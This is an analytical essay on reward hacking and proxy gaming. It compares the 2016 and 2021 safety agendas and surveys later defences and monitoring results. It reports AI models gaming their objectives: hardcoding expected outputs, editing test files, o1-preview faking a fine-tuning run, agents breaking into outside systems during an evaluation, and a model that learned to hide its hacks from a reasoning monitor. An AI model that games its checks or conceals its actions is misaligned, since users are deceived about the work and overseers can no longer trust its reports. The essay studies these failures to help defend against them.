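The later post also questions whether robustness research, most of which concerned images, applies to the reward models that developers use for chatbots, which rate text. Attacks on image classifiers are powerful because the attacker can adjust every pixel by tiny amounts, in the direction that increases the error fastest. Text can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, and attacks on it were weaker. According to Hendrycks, little knowledge seemed to pass between research on images and research on text.

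The post also records an objection without necessarily accepting it. If both networks are intelligent enough to reason about each other, they might collude, and the defences of one against the other would not matter. A reward model that only turns text into a number can't collude, since it has nothing to gain from an agreement. Collusion could become relevant if developers use capable agents as judges.

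Amodei and colleagues had compared reward exploitation to an attack before 2021. They wrote that a learning system has an "adversarial relationship" with its reward function, but they treated adversarial examples as only one part of the problem. In the 2021 paper, the comparison became the main argument.

### Approval as a proxy

The other new emphasis is on human approval. Hendrycks and colleagues call deception a notable failure of approval-based proxies, since a system can win approval by doing good work or by giving a false impression of it. In the section on monitoring, they add that an advanced agent might become deceptive "not out of malice" but because deception helps it maximize approval. They compare this to Volkswagen designing cars to get around emissions monitors.

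"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes remedies based on monitoring. Anomaly detectors could flag when a model is making false statements or behaving unexpectedly, and help people decide when to stop it. Researchers could train models to be honest. Other systems could check claims that a person couldn't verify in a reasonable time, possibly by having models produce opposing arguments.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had dealt with much of this problem under scalable oversight. They imagined that the true reward comes from a detailed human evaluation of the office, and that the agent sees this reward in only a small fraction of its training runs, though it is judged on all of them. The agent might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt takes less effort. Sweeping a mess under the rug would please a person who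 glances at the room, but that reaction would no longer predict the real reward, so an agent trying to maximize the real reward would avoid doing it.

This solution requires a trustworthy evaluation, even if only a rare one. The 2021 passage considers the harder case in which the approval may be wrong, as when labellers approved a robot hand that only seemed to grasp. In their discussion of proxy gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention the 2016 worry that an agent might coerce the person who supplies its reward.

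### The two statements compared

| | Amodei and colleagues on reward hacking | Hendrycks and colleagues on proxy gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who exploits | Usually a learning agent; also an evolutionary algorithm | Any optimizer or adversary, including students, academics and bounty hunters |
| What they exploit | A formal reward or objective function, or the device that computes it | Any proxy for an objective, including a learned utility function or human approval |
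| Causes | Partially observed goals, complicated systems, abstract rewards, Goodhart's law, feedback loops, environmental embedding | Goodhart's law, errors in learned proxies, people's susceptibility to deception |
| Examples | A cleaning robot, a circuit that became a radio, ads in large type | Cobra bounties, grades, citation counts, a boat race |
| Remedies | Ten, mostly changes to the agent or its reward function | Adversarially robust reward functions, regular tests for loopholes, anomaly detection, honest models, checks on their claims |
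| Suggested experiment | Environments in which an agent can distort its own perception | None specific to proxy gaming |

The discussion of proxy gaming in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" covers more kinds of optimizer than the 2016 paper did, but explains less about how they exploit their objectives. It omits partially observed goals, bugs in complicated systems and tampering with the reward. It also omits most of the 2016 paper's ten remedies, including reward capping, model lookahead and adversarial blinding.

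Partial observation is the most serious loss, because it limits what robustness can do. Suppose an office with a true value of 9 and an office with a true value of 2 produce the same photograph, because the dirt in the second is out of view. A network given only the photograph must rate both the same, so its rating is wrong by at least 3.5 for one of them. With ε = 3.5, the guarantee above allows a loss of 7 points, the whole difference between the two offices. Adversarial training on photographs cannot improve on this. The designer needs another camera, or a person to check the areas the photograph misses.

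The guarantee doesn't cover tampering. An agent that overwrites the stored score is no longer maximizing Û, so the accuracy of Û doesn't matter. Preventing this requires secure software and hardware, and Amodei and colleagues had suggested isolating the agent from its reward signal. The 2021 paper has a section on computer security, but it mainly concerns people who break into systems, with or without machine learning.

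"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" covers other parts of the 2016 list under different headings. It discusses feedback loops under unintended consequences, as a hazard to users of recommender systems. One defence it describes against adversarial images, comparing several cameras to find inconsistencies, closely resembles the 2016 proposal to combine multiple rewards. A reader who knew both papers could connect these parts, but the passage on proxy gaming alone gives the impression that the problem is mainly one of a flawed network and a determined opponent.

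### Exploited proxies under other headings

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss engagement under value learning, where they attribute the problem to the measure, and under unintended consequences, where they treat the harm to platforms' users as an accident. They do not use engagement as an example of proxy gaming.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" separates unintended consequences from gaming by saying that optimizing agents "may work towards subverting a proxy", while in other situations neither side intends the outcome. This distinction is clear enough for the cobra breeders, who exploited the bounty deliberately. But no one at OpenAI intended the boat to go in circles, and the agent did not intend to subvert anything. By this test, the boat race is an unintended consequence, like the platforms' promotion of angry posts. If the agent's search for points is enough to count as gaming, then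 a recommender that raises its score by promoting angry posts seems to be gaming its proxy as well.

Other examples of exploited measures are scattered through the paper. Its monitoring section uses the story of Ofria's digital organisms to illustrate covert behaviour that a monitor might miss, rather than the defeat of an experimenter's objective. At the start of its alignment section, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" describes the economy as roughly maximizing material wealth, and warns that extreme automation could make measures such as GDP a worse guide to what people value. It never connects this example with proxy gaming, though the example includes a proxy, an optimizer and a goal that the proxy stops tracking.

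The 2021 paper only partly contains the broad category that later readers associate with it. The opening sentence covers any proxy and any optimizer, but the paper places several of the best-known cases elsewhere, apparently according to which kind of research might help. For example, a recommender needs a better measure of wellbeing, which is a problem for value learning, while a network that an agent can fool needs to be harder to fool.

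### Evidence that the paper leaves out

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" doesn't use the term "reward hacking". It does use "overoptimize" when describing the students and the academics, and a figure at the start of the alignment section lists "prevent overoptimization" beside proxy gaming. But the paper doesn't explain the term or mention that anyone had measured the effect in a machine-learning system.

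By 2021 Ibarz and colleagues, working with Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues, working with summaries, had trained networks to maximize a learned reward, the same setup that the central argument describes. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" cites neither study. It also omits the papers on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues, and DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming. It does cite a 2018 agenda on reward modelling by Leike and colleagues, which Hendrycks and colleagues discuss briefly as related work, noting that it concentrates on reinforcement learning but also stresses adversarial training.

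The authors almost certainly knew about this research. They thank Jonathan Uesato, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, for feedback. They also thank Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton, who published their formulas for overoptimization with Schulman the following year. They may have left the research out because the paper covers twelve problems and discusses none at length. The omission still weakens the passage, which supports its main claim with an analogy when direct experimental evidence was available.

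### Why the authors restated the problem

The paper does not explain why it uses a new name. Hendrycks and colleagues revised the 2016 list by keeping problems that remained unsolved, adding some that had come with large pretrained models, and widening the scope to include the setting in which people use AI. They say some parts of the alignment section extend the earlier paper's themes. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a preview of the paper, also gives recent large-scale models as a reason for needing a new roadmap.

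Hendrycks wanted to recruit from the wider machine-learning community, as the summary in the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* also states. In an accompanying opinion, he points out that most of that community works on deep learning for text or images and does not use the equations and algorithms of reinforcement learning. He accepts that an existential catastrophe would probably require agents that can plan and act over many steps, but argues that researchers can often study the relevant problems better outside small grid environments and simulated robots.

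The word "reward" would have suited this purpose badly, because people who train classifiers don't usually speak of rewards. They do know about measures that fail to capture what matters, and many of them had worked on adversarial examples. The opinion in the Alignment Newsletter says that adversarial robustness "is needed for proxy gaming", and complains that people in AI alignment had excluded or sneered at researchers who study adversaries.

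Hendrycks admits to choosing other words with the audience in mind. He and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because it would have put off most academics, and they kept existential risk implicit or wrote of a "permanent catastrophe". To explain how a system can come to pursue goals other than the one its designers wrote down, they quoted a 1977 book on why organizations and other systems fail, which they expected to be more convincing than the usual arguments. None of these remarks is about the term "proxy gaming", but they make it likely that the change of vocabulary had as much to do with recruitment as with any discovery about how objectives fail.

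The technology had also changed. Hendrycks had begun collecting ideas for the paper five years earlier, and says that a version written in autumn 2020 would have been far more confused, because it took about a year to reorient after GPT-3. The paper's emphasis on learned utility functions and human approval fits the shift from games with a built-in score to language models without one.

The older name, reward hacking, remained in use. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, named it in its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* as one of the risks it wanted researchers to measure. The request also refers to an adversarial relationship between a system and its designers, so people could keep the old term and still think of the problem as one of attack and defence.

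### How the authors rated the problem

An appendix to the paper rates each of the twelve problems from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. The table shows the ratings for proxy gaming and five related problems.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Value learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |
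| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Value clarification | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Three dots for importance mean that progress would directly reduce the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes. Two for neglectedness mean that the problem gets some attention at leading conferences, or that researchers are working on related problems. Two for tractability mean that the authors expected reliable and continual progress. The opinion in the Alignment Newsletter explains how each problem relates to existential risk, with only the word "Obvious" for proxy gaming.

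Hendrycks and colleagues call the ratings a rough sketch and give no method for checking them. Hendrycks, writing online as Dan H, later said that proxy gaming is easier to work on than value clarification because some of the paper's directions are less concrete than others. That is at least consistent with the difference between the two problems' ratings.

Two more tables mark which risks and hazards research on each problem would help with. Proxy gaming is marked for the reliability of individual machine-learning systems and for future risks, but not for near-term risks to institutions and society, even though three of its four examples come from government, schools and universities. Value learning and unintended consequences, where the authors discuss engagement, are marked for those near-term risks. The examples of the cobras and the students seem meant to explain a technical problem,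 and the authors did not expect research on proxy gaming to solve problems in schools.

In both tables, proxy gaming has the same marks as adversarial robustness, a combination no other problem on the list shares. Among hazards, both are marked for known problems with unknown details and for adversaries and deception. The four concrete directions for alignment research in the later post by Hendrycks and a co-author are honesty, averseness to power, moral decision-making and automated moral philosophy, and do not include proxy gaming. The post puts the argument about one network exploiting another under adversarial robustness, whose importance has risen from two dots to three, and lists proxy gaming among the hazards that anomaly detectors should catch.

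## Robustness and monitoring as remedies, and how they have fared

Hendrycks and colleagues called advances in robustness and monitoring key to mitigating proxy gaming. Robustness makes a proxy harder to exploit, and monitoring is supposed to catch the exploits that still occur. By late 2026 researchers had tested both on learned reward models and on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. The usual proxy for a coding agent is a set of tests that its program must pass.

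### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can train an ensemble of reward models, each on a different part of the data or from a different random starting point, and combine their scores. One cautious method is to subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their average, so an answer scores lower when the models disagree about it.

Suppose three reward models score a sound answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a page of gibberish at 0, 1 and 5. Both average 2.0. Subtracting the standard deviation from each average leaves the sound answer at about 1.9 and lowers the gibberish to about −0.2. But if all three models have learned to score longer answers higher, they might give a padded answer 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, and it would rank first even after the subtraction.

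Several groups tried ensembles of reward models from 2023 onwards. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), these slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. The paper's own measurements suggest why. The correlation between an answer's quality and how much two reward models disagreed about it was only −0.05 for ordinary answers, but −0.70 for answers an attacker had written to provoke disagreement. Penalizing every disagreement therefore adds noise to normal training, although a very large disagreement is a good sign of an exploit.

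An ensemble of reward models is a weak form of the 2016 proposal to combine multiple rewards, because models trained on the same people's comparisons all lack whatever information those comparisons leave out. By contrast, a robot that relies on a camera, a dust sensor and a visitor's opinion has three different sources of information about the office.

### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, the developer looks for a reward model's errors before the optimizer finds them. Bukharin and colleagues train a language model to attack a target reward model. The attacker must write answers that the target scores above its average for ordinary answers. The attacker's reward then rises with the target's score and falls with a second reward model's score, which counts several times as much. The developer keeps the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pairs each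 with an ordinary answer marked as better, adds about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrains the target from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

In attacks on three leading reward models, human judges agreed that the model had preferred a worse answer in 79 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Automated judges were less reliable. For one reward model, people confirmed 83 per cent of the attacks but a large language model confirmed only 24 per cent, possibly because the attacks fooled it too.

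A language model trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model, but its best quality was only slightly higher. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed most of the benefit. The method uses about three times as much computing as ordinary training, and it can't find an error that both reward models share.

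Bukharin and colleagues credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with the idea of an adversarial reward function, and note that it was never built for that paper. In their method, a second reward model replaces the human judgement that the 2016 version relied on, which makes the search practical but also explains why it misses some errors. The attack failed after two rounds, which shows only that one kind of attacker had stopped finding errors. Robustness could in theory give a stronger guarantee, but that would require a limit on the largest error anywhere the optimizer can reach.

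Other researchers have found similar benefits. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and an automated judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training was not significantly better than a medium amount.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a separate network to check it. This auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. A second language model, the hacker, learns to get high scores without alarming the auditor, and the auditor keeps learning from the hacker's successes. The developer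 then freezes the auditor and uses it in ordinary training, where the reward becomes

gated reward = reward × A^γ,

with γ setting how severe the check is. If γ is 1, an answer with a reward of 4 keeps 3.6 points when the auditor is 90 per cent confident in it, and only 0.4 points when the auditor is 10 per cent confident.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model could solve programming problems properly or game the tests it could see, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. The second column gives the share of answers that gamed the tests, and the third gives the share of problems solved, as measured by tests the model could not see.

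| Training | Gamed the tests | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With an ensemble | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| With Bukharin and colleagues' method | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

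The auditor gave the best results on both measures, and also for flattery and excessive length. But the model still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The auditor is a learned proxy too, and it stays frozen while the language model trains against it. Beigi and colleagues expect it to hold up because ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the hacker did. It did hold up in training runs of the length they tried, but the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments are a reason for caution about longer ones.

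They also found that a hacker rewarded only for gaming code became 22.5 per cent more sycophantic, and that an auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped against others. If the auditor result holds up, developers may be able to defend against some exploits they haven't seen.

### Repairing a reward function

When a designer has written the reward function by hand, people's judgements can correct it instead of replacing it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the original proxy and learn a correction g, so that

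repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

Each round begins by training an agent on the current reward. An evaluator then compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. A neural network adjusts g to agree with the comparisons, which gives the reward for the next round.

A comparison between two runs does not show which run's reward was wrong. In the invented boat race, circling the lagoon earned 1,500 points and finishing earned 100. If the evaluator prefers the run that finishes, the network could add 1,500 points for finishing or subtract 1,500 from circling. The method favours subtracting points, because proxies that lead to reward hacking usually reward something too highly. It also discourages any change where the original proxy already ranks two runs correctly. Both biases weaken over the rounds in case the assumption is wrong.

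Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and on the tomato-watering gridworld. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative method did significantly better in any of these four environments, and the repaired rewards produced agents that outperformed the reference policy. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It also worked with a reference policy that acted at random, so that policy doesn't have to be good as long as it gives the evaluator a useful contrast.

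The evaluator was a program with access to the true reward, because comparisons by human experts would have cost too much. Real people would make errors that the program did not, as the labellers did when they approved of the robot hand. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, agents could train longer on the repaired reward without harm, but in the glucose simulation longer training eventually made the results worse.

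### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

Pan and colleagues set a detection task called Polynomaly because they had found sudden changes in behaviour in larger networks. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not optimal, and a second policy of unknown quality. It must classify the second policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. The task includes 74 policies from the traffic and pandemic simulations, 38 of them problematic.

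Their simple detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measure how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. Two average these differences over the run, using standard measures of distance between probability distributions (Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger), and the third takes the range of the differences. The table gives the probability that each detector assigns a higher anomaly score to a random problematic policy than to a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

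| Simulation and fault in the proxy | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed instead of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

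Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The two detectors based on averages did barely better than guessing on the proxy that led larger networks to stop their cars on the slip road. The detector based on the range worked best in the pandemic simulation, perhaps because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly on the few days when they imposed early restrictions. A developer would have to know the kind of failure in advance to choose the right detector.

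A detector of this kind also measures only how unusual a policy is. Move 37 would have looked anomalous next to an ordinary Go player's choices, and so would any policy that found a much better way to reach the true goal. Pan and colleagues point out that if developers train a policy to avoid setting off a detector, the training will also favor ways of evading it, so the detector must be robust to that pressure.

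In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors, each for a different kind of exploit, and compared the results with human experts' judgements on 2,156 training episodes. The combined detector found 81.7 per cent of the episodes that the experts considered hacking, and 78.4 per cent of its alarms were correct. In another version of the study, they used "evaluator stress tests", which change superficial features of an answer, such as its formatting, and check whether its score changes. For language models, these tests found 78.6 per cent of the hacking cases, and 74.2 per cent of the alarms were correct.

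These figures depend on how common hacking is. The experts labelled 21.3 per cent of the episodes, about 459, as hacking. If the published rates apply to the whole set, the detector caught about 375 of these and raised about 103 false alarms among the 1,697 normal episodes, a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent. If only 1 per cent of episodes involved hacking, a detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 82 of the 100 hacks in 10,000 episodes and raise about 600 false alarms. Only 12 per cent of its alarms would be correct, and reviewers might stop taking them seriously.

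A more basic limitation is that two of the six detectors, including the one that contributes most, compare the proxy with the true objective. A developer who could measure the true objective in every episode would have little need for a proxy. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined true objective, and they also expect agents in real use to learn to evade detectors.

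### Coding agents and the tests they must pass

Tests are a convenient proxy for working software because a computer can run them in seconds. But they check only some of what a program should do, and an agent that can edit files can often change the tests themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its score in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at one set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1 per cent) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rate was higher in the first set mainly because o3 could read the scoring code there.

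ImpossibleBench, also from 2025, measures the tendency more directly. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. Leading models exploited such tasks up to 76 per cent of the time, and stronger models generally cheated more (ImpossibleBench, cited in Gomez, 2026, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*).

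Giving an agent an impossible task adapts the trip wire proposed in 2016 to measure the agent's tendency to exploit its objective before it is used, rather than to stop it during use. The test has the weakness that Amodei and colleagues foresaw, that a capable agent might recognize the trap. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Google's newest model is much more aware of being evaluated and that the effect on its results is unclear.

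Later models have done better on tests of this kind, though by uneven amounts. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5 per cent, or 20 per cent when it was told not to hack. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 per cent. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the same kind of instruction appears to have increased Opus 4.6's hacking rate from 24 to 31.6 per cent.

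Gomez studied accidentally defective tests, such as ones that rejected correct solutions. Eight models each attempted nine programming problems with such tests five times, and in 23.6 per cent of the 360 runs they wrote the expected answers into their code or altered the test files. When the tests were sound, hacking was close to zero. This suggests that much of the reward hacking in coding comes from defective tests, and that the careful engineering Amodei and colleagues recommended would help.

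Gomez then tried three changes that required no retraining. Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced hacking to 16.9 per cent. A written policy against hardcoding answers and editing tests reduced it to 9.7 per cent. A tool that let the agent report a problem with the tests reduced it to 15 per cent alone and to 5.3 per cent when combined with the policy. The share of problems solved stayed about the same (50.6 per cent before and 52.5 per cent after), so the agents were not just giving up more often. Agents that filed a report almost never hacked in the same run.

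None of the ten remedies of 2016 gives the agent a legitimate way to report that its task is broken. Such reports also helped with monitoring, by revealing defects that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning had missed. But the evidence comes from only nine problems, with hacking rates ranging from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent. Gomez had also excluded six models that rarely hacked in a first test, so 23.6 per cent is not an average for all leading models. With both the policy and the reporting tool in place, the 19 remaining hacks all came from two Gemini models. One of these models hacked more often with either change alone than with neither.

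The security company Gray Swan has tested some of the latest models on 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Models from several other companies, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates above 10 per cent. The differences on this test show that some developers have reduced hacking much further than others. Comparing these rates with METR's 30 per cent or ImpossibleBench's 76 per cent wouldn't reveal a trend, because each test gives models different opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan argues that even a small rate matters, because an agent may have many opportunities to cheat each day.

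### Whether learned hacking spreads

Low rates of hacking matter more if learning to hack changes a model's behaviour in other ways, and Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it can. Its researchers trained a model on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat. At about the time successful hacks exceeded 2 per cent of its attempts, its misbehaviour scores began to rise on all six of the researchers' other evaluations. Some of that misbehaviour involved avoiding human oversight.

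In a comparison run, the researchers penalized hacking, and misbehaviour did not increase. Ordinary safety training was less effective. It improved the model's behaviour in conversations but left problems when the model worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider variety of situations helped, as did telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. With that instruction, the model kept hacking, but the hacking mostly stopped leading to other misbehaviour, apparently because the model no longer learned to associate hacking with breaking rules.

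Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, openly available models learned to hack consistently and showed serious misbehaviour in some evaluations but not others. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that also cheated outside their training tasks, for example against a chess program, but showed almost no other misalignment.

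In August 2026, Anthropic reported a narrower effect after deliberately training a version of Claude Opus on 80 environments that had allowed reward hacking. According to the essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model cheated readily on graded tasks. When a user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the normal version unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. The evidence that hacking spreads from one graded task to another is therefore fairly strong, but whether it leads to misbehaviour elsewhere seems to depend on the model and how it learned to hack.

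Anthropic had a practical reason to run such a study. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* reports that in spring 2026 the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and found that more than 10 per cent of them had problems. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms.

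### When a monitor becomes a proxy

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers something else to monitor. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI's researchers used one language model to read another's reasoning as it worked on coding tasks. The monitor caught reward hacking much more reliably than one that saw only the actions and outputs, because the monitored model often wrote down its plan to cheat.

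Monitors are useful only when they are running. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were given tasks that were impossible as set up. They looked for ways around them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gomez, OpenAI's monitors weren't running on that evaluation, and the company concluded that they would otherwise have flagged the activity more than a day before the break-in.

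A monitor also becomes less informative if developers train a model to satisfy it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. If training penalizes signs of hacking in the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training reinforces whichever works.

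The model learned to mention its hacks less often. Over the run, according to figures Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of its hacks at the start and 36.4 per cent by the end.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's reasoning had become. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, from 100 to 126, the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the hacking got worse.

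This was a small run that was not part of any product, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which it had hidden the reasoning from the training process. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the difference. The reasoning had been a good proxy for what the model was doing as long as nobody optimized it, which is nearly the original form of Goodhart's law.

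Honesty, another remedy from the 2021 agenda, has run into the same problem. According to Xataka, Anthropic rewarded Claude Mythos Preview for being honest, and the model learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because they raised its score. The company went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

Google's stated policy, which Mowshowitz quotes, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Instead, it uses the hacks they detect to repair the environments in which a model learned to cheat. These repairs still put some indirect pressure on the model's reasoning, because they remove the hacks that monitors can detect and leave the others. Mowshowitz thinks such methods have not yet been strong enough to make the reasoning much less informative, though other factors are making it harder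 to monitor.

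## Whether one category should cover all these cases

Two failures can fit the 2021 definition of proxy gaming and still need different fixes. Adversarial training makes a reward model less likely to overrate padded answers, but it can't stop a coding agent from editing its tests, and a written policy against editing tests doesn't correct a reward model that overrates length. The label may still be a good one, because a category can be useful for explaining why failures happen even if it doesn't identify how to fix them.

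### The case for a wide category

The main argument for a single category is that the same thing happens whether a training algorithm, an agent or a person is searching for high scores. The search selects only for the score, so it may not preserve whatever made the score track the goal.

Some researchers apply this account well beyond AI. In a 2023 article whose title lists "dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails", John, Caldwell and colleagues describe proxy failure as an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. The article comes first in the further reading for the chapter *Single Agent Safety* in Hendrycks's AI safety textbook. In Hanoi in 1902, for example, French officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and residents began cutting off the tails and leaving the rats alive. A peahen can't inspect a male's genes, so she chooses by his tail, and over many generations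 the tails get larger.

Even if an account this general is true, it would be more useful in practice if a defence against one kind of gaming also worked against others. There is some evidence that this happens. Beigi and colleagues found that a model rewarded for gaming code tests also became more sycophantic, and that an auditor trained on one exploit helped against others. But they studied only language models, so their results link flattery with cheating on tests without showing that either is related to what bounty hunters do.

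A broad category also lets safety researchers use evidence from deployed systems. In 2021, most of the known exploits by learning agents came from games and simulators, while recommender systems already affected millions of people. This argument has become less important because coding agents now provide plenty of evidence from ordinary use.

The third argument is that a wide category lets researchers outside reinforcement learning work on the problem. In the recorded talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) described two experiments that people working on language models could do immediately. One uses the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a better reward model serves as the ground truth. In the other, a neural network labels an environment with imperfect rewards, an agent trains on those labels, and the researcher checks how the agent does on the real rewards. Hendrycks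 also pointed to new attacks on text classifiers that use gradients, as attacks on images do. These attacks could reduce a film-review classifier's accuracy from very high to very low, which made the comparison between a reward model and an attacked classifier more convincing for text than it had been in 2021.

Language-model researchers took up the problem in large numbers. The name "proxy gaming" probably did not attract them, since most of them call the problem "reward hacking". The spread of chatbots trained on human ratings probably did more, because many people then had to worry about flaws in their own reward models.

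### Where later agendas put proxy gaming

The 2021 paper listed proxy gaming as a problem in alignment, but a year later its main author no longer treated it as a separate research problem. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes "proxy misspecification" among eight speculative hazards, but its table of twelve research problems has no entry for proxy gaming and the work is divided among four other problems. Adversarial robustness would make proxies harder to exploit, anomaly detection would show when a system is exploiting one, and research on moral decision-making and value clarification would make proxies better represent what people value.

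In the 2022 post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that proxy gaming was "not clearly an area in its own right". They thought it looked like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent functionality, applied to tasks that involve a series of decisions. They said a distinct area might emerge later, but meanwhile discussed gameable proxies under adversarial robustness.

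Hendrycks's online ML Safety Course covers proxy gaming in a lecture on detecting emergent behaviour, before the part on alignment. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, an announcement for prospective students, lists it among the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the 2023 talk, Hendrycks introduced proxy gaming under robustness as another name for what earlier speakers had called reward hacking, and returned to it under monitoring.

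Later in 2023, writing about catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and two co-authors put proxy gaming under the heading of rogue AIs. They listed it first among four ways people might lose control of an AI system, followed by goal drift, power-seeking and deception.

These moves are easier to understand if proxy gaming is treated as a hazard rather than a field of research. Fire is a single hazard, although making smoke alarms and making fireproof doors are different work. In the same way, a wide category can still make sense even if its members need different remedies. But accepting this view means giving up the hope that research on one general cause would be worth more than fixing each case, which was part of the reason for grouping the failures in 2016.

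### Training rewards and users' tasks

The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that a category as wide as reward hacking merges two failures that can have different causes. In misspecified-reward exploitation, reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that developers would have preferred not to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described to it in words. The objection applies equally to proxy gaming.

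| | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy | The reward function used in training | A measure the model knows about, such as a set of tests |
| Whose intention fails | The developer's | The user's |
| Did training optimize the model against this proxy? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What an observer needs to know | The behaviour and the reward function behind it | The behaviour and the task |

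In an example from METR, researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with further training, without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview rewrote the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights, so that it looked as if fine-tuning had taken place. This is plainly task gaming, even though the result doesn't reveal whether o1-preview had ever earned reward for such tricks.

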